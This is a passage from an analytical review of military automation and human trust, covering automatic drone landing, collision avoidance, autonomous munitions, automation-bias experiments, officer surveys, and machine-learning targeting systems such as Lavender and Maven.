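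But this comparison does not isolate the effect of automatic landing either. At least 11 of the Gray Eagle's 35 serious accidents appear to have begun with engine trouble, and in seven the aircraft lost its radio link. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2017) also reports that Army officials thought training shortfalls had contributed to the high accident rate, and that 61 of 73 Army drone units flew less than half their minimum training hours in fiscal 2015. The Army used cheap operators and automatic landing together, so their effects are hard to separate.

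The definition of a serious accident also distorts the figures, because an accident counted as serious only if it caused more than $1 million of damage. The Shadow drone had 271 accidents, but each aircraft cost less than that, so only one accident, a collision with a transport plane, counted as serious.

Aircraft age is another confounder. In *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018) criticise an earlier study that compared the Predator's accident rate of 14.2 per 100,000 hours with 1.6 for the A-10, a crewed attack jet. At the start of the period studied, the Predator fleet had flown about 17,000 hours and the A-10 fleet nearly 3.8 million. Accident rates usually fall as a fleet gains experience, as they did for the Air Force's drones. The Reaper's accident rate was lowest in 2017. A Reaper first landed itself in 2018, according to Unmanned Systems Technology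 (2018), so automatic landing cannot explain the earlier improvement.

The rate of the costliest Air Force drone accidents later rose to 2.91 per 100,000 hours in fiscal 2023, the highest in seven years, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024). By then the service was teaching automatic landing. However, with six Reapers destroyed that year, a few accidents could change the rate substantially.

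Automation also changed the mistakes people made. Koch (2021), in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*, attributes an average of 41 percent of accidents over five years with the Army's Gray Eagle, which lands automatically, to human error. The Pentagon's figure for the Predator, which pilots landed by hand, was 36 percent. Army operators often made their errors before take-off, while preparing the computer. One crew forgot to load the terrain data, and the drone flew into the ground. Another entered the wrong settings for a lost radio link, and the drone ran out of fuel.

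Route Fifty notes that the Air Force's Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, already landed automatically, so a general hostility to automatic landing cannot explain the service's delay with the Predator. Automatic landing was probably easier to accept in a new design than to pay for as a retrofit. But the Predator was also armed and closer to the work of a combat pilot, so pilots' professional identity may still have contributed to the delay.

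When the Air Force finally adopted automatic landing, it emphasised convenience. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reports that moving Reapers to another base had required about 55 maintainers, along with ground stations and other equipment. With automatic landing, ten people and a pallet and a half of gear were enough. This suited a new plan to scatter aircraft among small airfields to make them harder for an enemy to hit. An officer quoted in Holloman Air Force Base's *Untethered MQ-9 from Creech lands at Holloman* also expected fewer accidents, but mentioned this after the changes to training and deployment. The service had resisted a safety argument in 2009, but accepted a machine that did the same job once it made Reapers easier to deploy.

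### A computer that takes the controls

In 2014, four years before a Reaper drone first landed itself, the Air Force began fitting its crewed F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which lets a computer take over from the pilot. Pilots who lose consciousness in a hard turn, or lose track of which way is up, can fly a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes had killed more F-16 pilots than any other kind.

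The system continually projects the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot has not reacted by the last moment when recovery is possible, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

Pilots had practical reasons to object. They often fly low to hide from radar or to attack, and an unwanted climb could spoil the attack or expose them to enemy fire. Older ground-warning systems had also annoyed them with false alarms. The engineers therefore put their requirements in strict order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. In flight tests, pilots dived towards terrain and pulled up as late as they were willing to. The engineers set the computer to act even later, with only about a second and a half to spare, and let the pilot override it.

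The computer waits so long to intervene that it leaves little margin for an error in the map or the projected path. But if it intervened earlier, it would interfere more often, and pilots might switch it off. By 2022 the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. In one case in 2016, a student passed out in a turn over Arizona, and the aircraft dived towards the ground until the computer pulled it up.

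These cases are better evidence than the drones' accident rates because flight recordings show what the pilot and the computer each did, and there is seldom much doubt that an unconscious pilot in a supersonic dive would have crashed. They are not evidence that pilots would accept a computer that chooses targets. An enemy might try to deceive such a computer, and a mistaken shot usually does far more harm than an unnecessary climb to avoid the ground. The pilots also gave up very little, since the computer takes control only when they have almost certainly lost the ability to use it.

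### Weapons that search for their own targets

An automatic gun such as Phalanx fires at missiles as they approach. Some other weapons fly out and search for a target, without a person having picked a specific one. Bode and Watts note that some writers call the automatic guns a first wave of autonomous weapons and Israel's Harpy part of a second. The United States developed weapons of the second kind and then mostly gave them up, which could be a sign that its officers disliked them.

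In the 1980s the US Navy fielded an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that could fly to an area and search for a ship with its own radar seeker. The Navy withdrew it in the 1990s without having fired it in combat. In *Army of None*, Scharre attributes officers' reluctance to use it largely to uncertainty about what the missile would find on arrival.

A Tomahawk flying at about 880 kilometres an hour needs about half an hour to cover 450 kilometres. In that time, a warship moving at 30 knots can travel 28 kilometres, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 2,500 square kilometres. If a merchant ship is in the same area, the missile might attack that instead. An officer could refuse to fire for this reason without objecting to automated weapons in general.

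The threat had also changed. The Soviet fleet that the missile was meant to sink no longer went to sea in large numbers, and American ships spent the 1990s mainly attacking targets on land. As China's navy grew, the United States developed a new long-range anti-ship missile, in service since 2018, that can find its target with its own sensors. This suggests that culture was not the main obstacle, since it should have kept the Navy away from such weapons even after a rival fleet appeared. The Navy did not simply return to its earlier position, however, because people still specify the target before launch.

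The Air Force cancelled its Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) in the 2000s, before it entered service. LOCAAS was a small jet-powered munition designed to search a battlefield with a laser scanner and compare the shapes it detected with stored models of tanks and missile launchers. Recognising a tank among trucks, wrecks and decoys is harder than finding a ship on open water, and by the time of the cancellation American forces were mostly fighting insurgents who had no tanks. Doubts about letting a weapon choose its targets may also have contributed, but we cannot tell from the cancellation alone whether they did.

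Israel lost about a hundred aircraft in the 1973 war, many of them to ground-based air defences, and wanted a way to attack radars without risking pilots. It later fielded Harpy, which circles over an area until it detects an enemy air defence radar, then dives into the radar. Radars are easier to identify than many other targets because they broadcast a distinctive signal when working. Harpy can also succeed without hitting anything, since a crew that switches off its radar to hide can no longer use it to guide missiles. Israel sold Harpy to several countries, including China, India, South Korea and Turkey.

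Easier identification is only part of the explanation. The United States developed its own radar-hunting missile, Tacit Rainbow, but cancelled it in 1991 after rising costs and disappointing tests. Its crewed aircraft could already fire missiles at radars from a distance. Israel and the United States made different decisions about much the same task, probably in part because Israel had fewer aircraft to lose.

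### Similar machines in different countries

Bode and Watts's catalogue of 28 systems suggests that countries with very different armed forces built similar air defences, at least for short range. This is evidence against the idea that a service's culture determined how much it automated. France's Crotale entered service in 1978, the Soviet AK-630M in 1979 and the American Phalanx in 1980. Modern versions of all three can track and fire automatically or under manual control.

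The reported speeds are similar as well. In automatic mode, several short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper, the British Rapier and the Russian Pantsir, take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 1.8 kilometres in that time. Navies and armies with little else in common faced the same low, fast missiles, so the need to respond quickly is a better explanation for these systems than any one service's habits.

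Bode and Watts chose their cases partly from countries that lead in autonomous weapons, and they did not look for armed forces that had considered automatic fire and rejected it. Their sample can show what adopters share, but not whether other countries faced the same missiles and refused. Any such refusal would weaken the argument that militaries automated because they needed speed. Countries also buy and copy one another's weapons, so the 28 systems reflect fewer than 28 independent decisions.

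The catalogue records what the weapons can do, but Bode and Watts point out that rules of engagement are mostly secret and that forces may own automatic functions they do not use. Two countries could therefore buy the same system and give it very different authority, as the US Army and Navy did with similar systems. The need for speed may explain why the automatic mode exists almost everywhere, but a military's organization has more influence on when people turn it on.

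Crotale's manufacturer, by contrast, added an infrared camera so that operators could see whether an object was a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone, which they could not tell from radar alone. Automation need not reduce what operators know, although a camera helps only if they have time to look at it.

### Designers who did not ask the users

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that the important differences between services often arise while contractors are writing the software, before the weapon reaches its crew, which is where comparisons usually begin. In the waterfall model of software development, developers fix the requirements first, then design, build, test and deliver the system. Users mostly try it near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive, so they may be left with a confusing display or a dangerous fault that nobody is willing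 to pay to fix.

Ding tested this idea on four American cases, the first of which was *Vincennes*. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe, who had served on ships with forerunners of Aegis during the Vietnam War, argued bitterly with his boss for this feature but lost. The Navy's review of the written requirements was one meeting of a few hours. Jaffe told this story after the accident, when it reflected well on him. Better evidence of weak testing comes from congressional auditors, who had finished their interviews about Aegis before *Vincennes* fired.

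Ding also offers an explanation for the false report that the airliner was descending. Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have received data on an aircraft that was descending. An alert about the change could have prevented this confusion, but the designers had not provided one.

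In the second case, Patriot, the fault with identification friend or foe (IFF) had appeared in training before 2003, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Ding recalls an earlier Patriot failure in 1991, when a Scud hit an American barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers after a Patriot computer had run for so long that a timing error spoiled its tracking. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they had not hurried to install it because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on that long.

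The third case contrasts with these failures. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the US Air Force scheduled flights with software from Kessel Run, an in-house unit that develops programs in short cycles and constantly consults users. When the surge of flights overloaded the program, the team repaired it within 12 hours with advice from users. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission, and that a failure would have had different consequences from a mistaken missile launch.

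The choice of cases limits what can be concluded from them. Three of the four are accidents, and because waterfall development was the Pentagon's normal practice, most systems involved in accidents would have been developed that way even if the method had no effect on safety. A stronger test would compare accident rates among systems of similar age and danger, only some of which involved users early in development. The NTDS programme of the 1960s, which brought in future crew members to test its software before their ship sailed, would be a useful case. Ding's theory also cannot explain why Patriot and Aegis crews made different errors, because both systems were developed through the same kind of process.

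Poor design can lead people to take authority back from a machine, as it did on the destroyer *John S. McCain*. The ship had touch-screen steering, installed without advice from the Navy's own specialists in fitting equipment to people. Crews regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid accidental turns. The captain did not understand some of the automatic functions and had become used to running the system in its backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards and let sailors at different stations take over the steering. On 21 August 2017, in a busy shipping lane near Singapore, the crew lost track of which station controlled what. The ship turned into the path of an oil tanker, and ten sailors died.

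## Experiments and surveys

In an experiment, researchers can change one thing, such as a display or the supposed source of advice, and keep everything else the same. They can also count the occasions when people handle a machine's advice well, which accident inquiries mostly miss. Surveys show what officers think they would do. Both methods are limited because the participants are not at war.

### The Navy's research after *Vincennes*

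McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace the Navy's main research programme on the subject, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), to the *Stark* and *Vincennes* incidents. The programme ran for about nine years. Much of the work took place in a laboratory with six workstations that imitated the consoles in an Aegis cruiser's combat information centre. Teams worked through simulated peacekeeping missions close to shore, where a ship's crew encounters many aircraft and cannot easily tell which are dangerous.

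The researchers first watched experienced officers use the Navy's existing equipment. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that the equipment served the officers poorly. The researchers then built a new display for the captain and the tactical action officer, based on two ideas about how experts decide. One is that they recognise a familiar pattern and act on it, so the display drew each track's history as a picture. The other is that when no pattern fits, they look for a story that explains the evidence, so the display listed the evidence for and against treating a track as a threat. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison write in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that they intended the display for any decision an officer must make quickly from ambiguous information.

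Eight expert teams tried the existing system with and without the new display. With the display, they spent less time asking one another to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical tracks early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. These gains are useful, but the sample was small and the display's designers evaluated it themselves. The results are also more relevant to missing a real threat, as *Stark*'s crew did, than to firing at a harmless aircraft.

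The programme also tested training, and its findings went into a self-paced course that crews could take aboard ship. In one experiment, training significantly changed team performance, but the researchers could not show that the level of stress affected it. Either the teams coped well with stress or, more likely, a laboratory cannot produce much of it.

Like the Navy's other remedies after *Vincennes*, TADMUS left the decision to the captain. The researchers did not test whether the ship would have done better in an automatic mode. The software behind the new display still had some influence over the decision, because it selected the evidence the captain saw.

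### Cadets, the public and an unreliable adviser

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave a much simpler task to many more people. (Kahn also co-wrote the comparison of Patriot and Aegis.) They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets were recruited from a compulsory course and offered a tiny amount of course credit, and about 45 percent of those invited took part.

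Each person had to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. The last five were harder, and one of the three features could be completely hidden.

After most answers, the person received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The survey described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. The person could then keep or change the answer. In about one round in nine, the person received no advice and could not change the answer.

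| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice, according to the summary tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer, according to the main text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
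| Did not change to the AI's right answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first two rows should match, because Kahn and colleagues always define switching as giving a final answer that differs from the first. They do not explain why the figures in the text are about half those in the tables. Counting the rounds without advice as rounds with no switching would not explain the gap, because it would lower the cadets' rate only from 14 percent to about 12. In both sets of figures, the cadets switched about two-fifths less often than the public, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the rates themselves.

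The cadets paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was supposed to be. On the lower set of figures, the cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 percent for one still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between them, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference to the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust by the cadets. But the experiment gave both kinds of adviser equal numbers of conditions with right and wrong advice, so the "well-tested" one was no more reliable. The cadets were responding sensibly to a claim they could not check. Relying on such claims would protect them from a poorly tested machine if the Army described it honestly, but it would not have helped a Patriot crew in 2003 whose instructors had taught them to trust the system.

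The clearest result is that cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did. The third row of the table includes rounds in which the AI was right, so it understates how often people followed wrong advice when the AI gave it. The fourth row excludes those rounds. Its margins of error are wide, at 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, but they do not overlap.

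Some of that difference may reflect skill at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice from a supposedly well-tested algorithm, so part of what Kahn and colleagues count as automation bias may have been reasonable. A difference between the groups remains when their model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. Someone who is right 77 percent of the time would get three or fewer right about a third of the time.

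The last row is much weaker evidence. Kahn and colleagues call the result algorithm aversion and conclude that people rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. But the cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the AI should have been right in about 258 of them. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, they already agreed with the AI in about 199 of those, which leaves about 59 in which they could have rejected its advice. The reported number of rejections is 229, so it probably includes many cases in which cadets kept their answer because the AI had just confirmed it. The experiment does not establish that either group was averse to algorithms.

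### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from an earlier experiment, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which gave the same task to about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to be more careful. To test this, they scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it.

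The results followed that curve. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the lowest scores, 25 percent for those with middling scores, and 16 percent for those with the highest. People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round right switched about 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every round wrong.

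The advice was right about half the time, so a person who switched was not necessarily relying too much on the machine. Better evidence comes from people who had done badly during practice. Among them, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than creating one, rose with knowledge and experience of AI, from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. The estimate for people with the most knowledge and experience is uncertain because only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

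Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets did better partly because of their military education and training in AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets knew much more about AI than the public sample and were more doubtful about it. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, whereas the public agreed. Yet in the statistical model, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes towards it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The model tested only for a steady rise or fall with knowledge, so it could have missed an effect that rises and then falls, like the curve described above. The cadets may also have done better because West Point selects capable people, or because they took a survey from their own course director more seriously.

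The two groups are also hard to compare because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used chatbots. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the first answer, but willingness to accept an AI's advice could easily have changed in three years. We cannot infer the direction of any change from the curve, because learning more about AI made some people rely on it more and others less. Repeating the survey with young members of the public today would be an inexpensive way to find out.

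### What officers would entrust to a machine

The aircraft experiments measured what people did with advice. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, instead asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which teach many future generals and admirals, how much they would trust various military uses of AI. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier account of the same survey, reports nearly 100 usable responses and notes that the sample does not represent the whole military.

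In October 2023 each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a large war against an equal opponent. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions, including the technology's purpose, its accuracy, how much control people kept, how many civilians died and who regulated it. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate how much each one affected trust.

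Officers gave an average trust rating of 0.68 to systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 to fully autonomous ones. They also trusted systems under full manual control less than those with shared control, so more human control did not always mean more trust. They were more willing to use AI to gather intelligence or protect troops than to carry out strikes, and they particularly distrusted strikes by fully autonomous systems. Both American and international regulation increased their trust. Being told that China or Russia had adopted the same technology did not increase it, which is evidence against the idea that officers will trust a machine because a rival has one.

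The number of civilian deaths affected the officers' trust most. Trust was 0.31 lower, or about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale, with the most deaths than with the fewest. It was 0.09 lower, or about a third of a point, under full autonomy than under shared control. The officers therefore seem to have judged these systems more by their results than by who made the decision.

Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical, but even fully autonomous systems scored above 0.5, the neutral point. Despite the title of the 2026 article, the scenario described a technology that the Army was already using in a war, not advice to leaders in a war room. The 2024 account presents the results as evidence about trust on the battlefield. Lushenko argues that the same attitudes probably apply at both levels, but an officer might accept a machine that finds tanks and still reject one that recommends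 starting a war.

Fear of blame may explain some of the answers. Officers who favoured congressional approval for military AI also trusted the technology more, and Lushenko suggests that approval could shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong. But the statistical evidence for the link between favouring approval and trusting AI is weak, and officers could want approval for other reasons, such as respect for civilian control.

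One officer wanted accuracy above 95 percent before trusting a strike system with no person to hold accountable. That threshold would be far too low for air defence. A system that mistook 5 percent of friendly flights for enemies would have made about 2,050 such errors over the 41,000 coalition flights in Iraq in 2003. An officer's general willingness to trust "accurate" systems therefore does not reliably predict whether that officer would accept a particular weapon.

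In November 2023 Lushenko gave a related survey to nearly 500 students training to be officers at civilian universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and accepted less accurate systems, especially when those systems helped most with the mission. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the caution of the West Point cadets, who were compared with civilians of their own age rather than with older officers, and who followed AI's bad advice less often than those civilians did.

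### Ground controllers and drones

In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) discuss their survey of about 450 American service members who direct air strikes from the ground or help to do so. When troops were under fire, the respondents, whose own lives could depend on the choice, tended to prefer an aircraft with a pilot aboard to a drone.

Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. They found no clear evidence that experience turns confidence into trust. On average, only 20 percent of the strikes the controllers had directed involved drones. Controllers with more experience of drones were slightly more likely to prefer them, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The preference for drones doubled among controllers who had more contact than average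 with drone pilots, but this result was also not statistically significant.

Jon Askonas and Colby Howard objected in War on the Rocks that many respondents might never have called in a drone strike, and that drone pilots care deeply about supporting troops. Macdonald and Schneider replied that they wanted to know why controllers held their views, whether or not those views were correct. A later article in War on the Rocks noted that the survey dated from 2014 and early 2015 and that trust could have grown since. The think tank CNAS (2018) blamed part of the distrust on the drone pilot's narrow view of the battlefield, which better equipment could widen.

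That last explanation makes the preference look less like prejudice, because a pilot's ability to see the surrounding area is a real capability. A person flew the drone and chose when to fire, so the preference also shouldn't be called algorithm aversion. The survey is better evidence that troops value a nearby pilot than that they distrust automated decisions.

### Rare errors and orders from above

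The biggest difference between the aircraft experiments and air defence is how often the machine was wrong. The adviser in the experiments was wrong about half the time, whereas Patriot shot down about one friendly flight in 20,000 in 2003. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of automation bias when a machine is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. Cadets who resist a bad adviser for ten rounds might therefore still miss a single serious error in months of duty. The survey also took a typical cadet 12 minutes, too short to produce the boredom that the Army worried about in Patriot crews.

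The experiments also treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so participants didn't have to weigh the losses that the earlier firing rule depends on. A cadet who rejected a false warning about a pictured aircraft might accept the same warning if a missile could be seconds from the ship, and might be right to.

The surveyed cadets and civilians also answered alone, while a crew works under orders. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that if a military, through its procedures, tells people to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the resulting errors come from the organization rather than from an operator's bias. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. Such an experiment could give two groups of crews the same machine and the same false tracks but different standing orders, just as the Army's orders for Patriot differed from the Navy's for Aegis.

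The preferences of people in the field do not necessarily decide what a military buys. Macdonald and Schneider note that by 2018 drones and increasingly autonomous weapons were central to the Pentagon's plans for keeping its technological lead, although the controllers they had surveyed preferred aircraft with a pilot on board.

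## Reports on machine-learning systems in current wars

Soldiers fighting in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran have worked with software that learned from data instead of following rules that engineers wrote. Developers train such a system by giving it thousands of labelled examples and adjusting it until its answers match the labels. The main weakness, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, is that accuracy can fall sharply and without warning when conditions differ from those in the examples. A model trained on overhead images of Houston might do badly over Russia or Germany. The Patriot missile system's written rules also failed, but engineers could find the rule at fault afterwards.

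A learned system usually produces a score, and people must choose the score above which they treat something as a target. That cut-off works like the threshold F/(F + M) in the firing rule, so whoever sets it decides how many mistakes are acceptable.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

Most attack drones in Ukraine are small aircraft that a pilot flies by video. The radio link is weakest near the target, where the drone drops behind trees or buildings and enemy jammers are close. Engineers designed final guidance for this part of the flight. The pilot marks an object on the screen while the link still works. The software then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone towards the object, even if jamming cuts the link.

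Other drones search for a target themselves. News reports often call both kinds autonomous, but they delegate very different decisions.

| Type of drone | Who picks the target | What happens if the link fails | Category in the US directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flown by a pilot throughout | The pilot | It usually misses or crashes | Neither |
| Final guidance | The pilot, before the link fails | It flies on to the marked object | Semi-autonomous |
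| Target search | Software, within an area and a list of target types that people set | It keeps searching and can attack | Autonomous |

Final guidance still takes some control away from the pilot. At 25 metres a second, a drone needs 20 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. If the link fails at the start of that stretch, the pilot cannot call off the attack, even if the soldiers below surrender or a civilian car pulls up beside them.

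Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation near the target raised a drone's chance of a hit from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the number of drones needed per hit falls from nearly seven to fewer than two. Such figures depend on developers and fighting units, who have reasons to praise the equipment, and pilots may save the better drones for easier targets. A hit rate also doesn't measure how often the software drifted to the wrong object. Bondar reported that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, roughly half a percent of the nearly two million drones it made that year.

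The best-known figure from 2026 covers drones of every kind, including those that a pilot flies all the way, so it does not update hers. It comes from a statement by Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, reported in Thomas (2026), *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. In September 2026 УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS and a constant link") described AI that helped drones navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but could not yet fully replace the operator.

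Tan uses Operation Spiderweb to discuss where semi-autonomous weapons end and autonomous ones begin. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at Russian air bases with 117 drones that it had hidden in trucks. The service later said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route to a designated target. The Ukrainian news site NewsOboz summarised a Financial Times report on such drones in *Українські дрони з ШІ змінюють хід війни* (Коваленко, 2025), whose headline described strikes "without a pilot". That description is accurate for the end of the flight, but people had chosen the airfields and the type of aircraft long before. Parked bombers are also unusually easy to recognise.

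The clearest reported case of a drone searching for its own targets is Russia's V2U. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that it could find and select targets by itself, using a computer module made by the American company Nvidia. Investigators can identify a drone's hardware from its wreck, but it is harder to establish whether its crew had let it choose a target on that flight. Ukraine also had a motive to publicise American chips in Russian weapons.

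Enemy jamming, more than speed, makes delegation attractive here, since a pilot with a working link has time to aim. A former Pentagon official drew the same lesson from Ukraine, writing in War on the Rocks that electronic warfare had made AI-enabled weapons necessary.

In Ukraine the push for automation has come from drone makers, units at the front and officials such as Fedorov, who has called for an "Army of Robots". Public reports record little organised resistance from the armed forces. Final guidance leaves drone pilots the choice of target and gives them more hits, so they have less reason to resist than theories of professional identity might suggest. They give up control mostly when they are about to lose it anyway, as did the F-16 pilots who accepted automatic collision avoidance.

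### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli army's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures to attack. By most accounts, Lavender scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Both are decision-support systems, so a person formally makes every decision.

Israel wanted machine-learning systems such as Gospel because its air force could strike targets faster than analysts could find them. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that in the 2021 war the new machine produced 100 a day. Yossi Sariel, who led the army's signals intelligence unit, argued in a 2021 book that people were a bottleneck in both finding and approving targets. Gospel gives an attacking force more targets, whereas Aegis addresses the older problem of saturation, in which a defending crew faces more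 missiles than it can handle.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on six unnamed intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, about one in ten of them wrongly, and officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that pace, checking all 37,000 would take about 206 hours of work, and roughly 3,700 of the names would be errors. (The army did not attack everyone on the list.)

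The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because the army was describing what the rules required and the officers were describing what people did. An analyst could break the rule on independent examination, or meet it with only a brief look at the target.

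Later reporting drew attention to the confidence cut-off, which can matter more than the length of the check. Kahn and colleagues conclude from a Washington Post investigation of December 2024 that the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. They put this in a footnote and describe the wider controversy as beyond their scope, so their conclusion should not be given too much weight.

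In a hypothetical example, a strict cut-off selects 1,000 people, of whom 95 percent are militants. That list contains 50 mistakes. If commanders lower the cut-off and add 4,000 people, of whom only 70 percent are militants, they add 1,200 more mistakes. A quarter of the longer list is then wrong, although the software has not changed. Longer checks would remove some of the mistakes, but only if the analysts had information that the software had not used. A commander who wants a long list has reason to accept both short checks and a low cut-off.

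The officers gave detailed testimony and say they used the system, but the public cannot tell how typical their units were. The army has records of the cut-offs on each date and the time between each recommendation and its approval, which could show whether those units were typical.

### Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video, which had overwhelmed the analysts. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir, combines satellite images, signals intelligence and other data on a digital map. When the software detects a possible target, a user can move it into a queue where staff check it, match it with a weapon and send it to a commander for approval. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said people previously did this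 across eight or nine separate systems.

The best-known evidence that machine-learning systems can reduce staffing comes from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, described in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). With Maven and about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. But the older cell worked in a real war, while the corps developed its methods largely in exercises, where no enemy is hiding to survive. The count of 20 also presumably omits the engineers who maintain the software and the people who collect and label its data. The reduction could still be very large, since even a full total of 200 would be about a tenth of the old figure.

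Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the corps aims to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. That would allow 72 seconds per decision if 20 people shared them equally, but only 3.6 seconds if the commander made them all. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require a minimum of five seconds before an autonomous lethal attack.

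The United States used Maven heavily in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits the system with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before it. Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose language model, helped sift the data and flag possible targets, according to Lyngaas's sources.

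The first day's total is a poor measure of how fast people and software can assess new targets, because planners can prepare targets months before a war. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) put the total at more than 2,000 by 5 March, which implies roughly 250 a day after the first. The lower rate suggests that much of the work behind the first day's total was finished before the war started, but it does not show that Maven had slowed down, because bombers, munitions and weather also limit the pace.

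General Michael Kurilla, who ran the 2025 bombing campaign against Iran, said Maven, which he helped build, could handle over 1,000 targets every 24 hours. Lyngaas adds that more data also required more people to review and approve the targets. Maven therefore looks more like a way for the available staff to attack additional targets than a way to cut staff.

Some early resistance came from outside the armed forces. Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven in 2018, and Google let its contract lapse. Inside the Pentagon, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then a senior intelligence officer, asked Maven's founding leader, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, whether the system was skipping steps in the targeting process. By September 2024 Whitworth was praising it as his agency's "marquee targeting program", according to the AI website LLMBase. The system may have improved enough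 to satisfy him, but he had also become head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which had taken over part of Maven, and officials tend to judge their own programmes more favourably.

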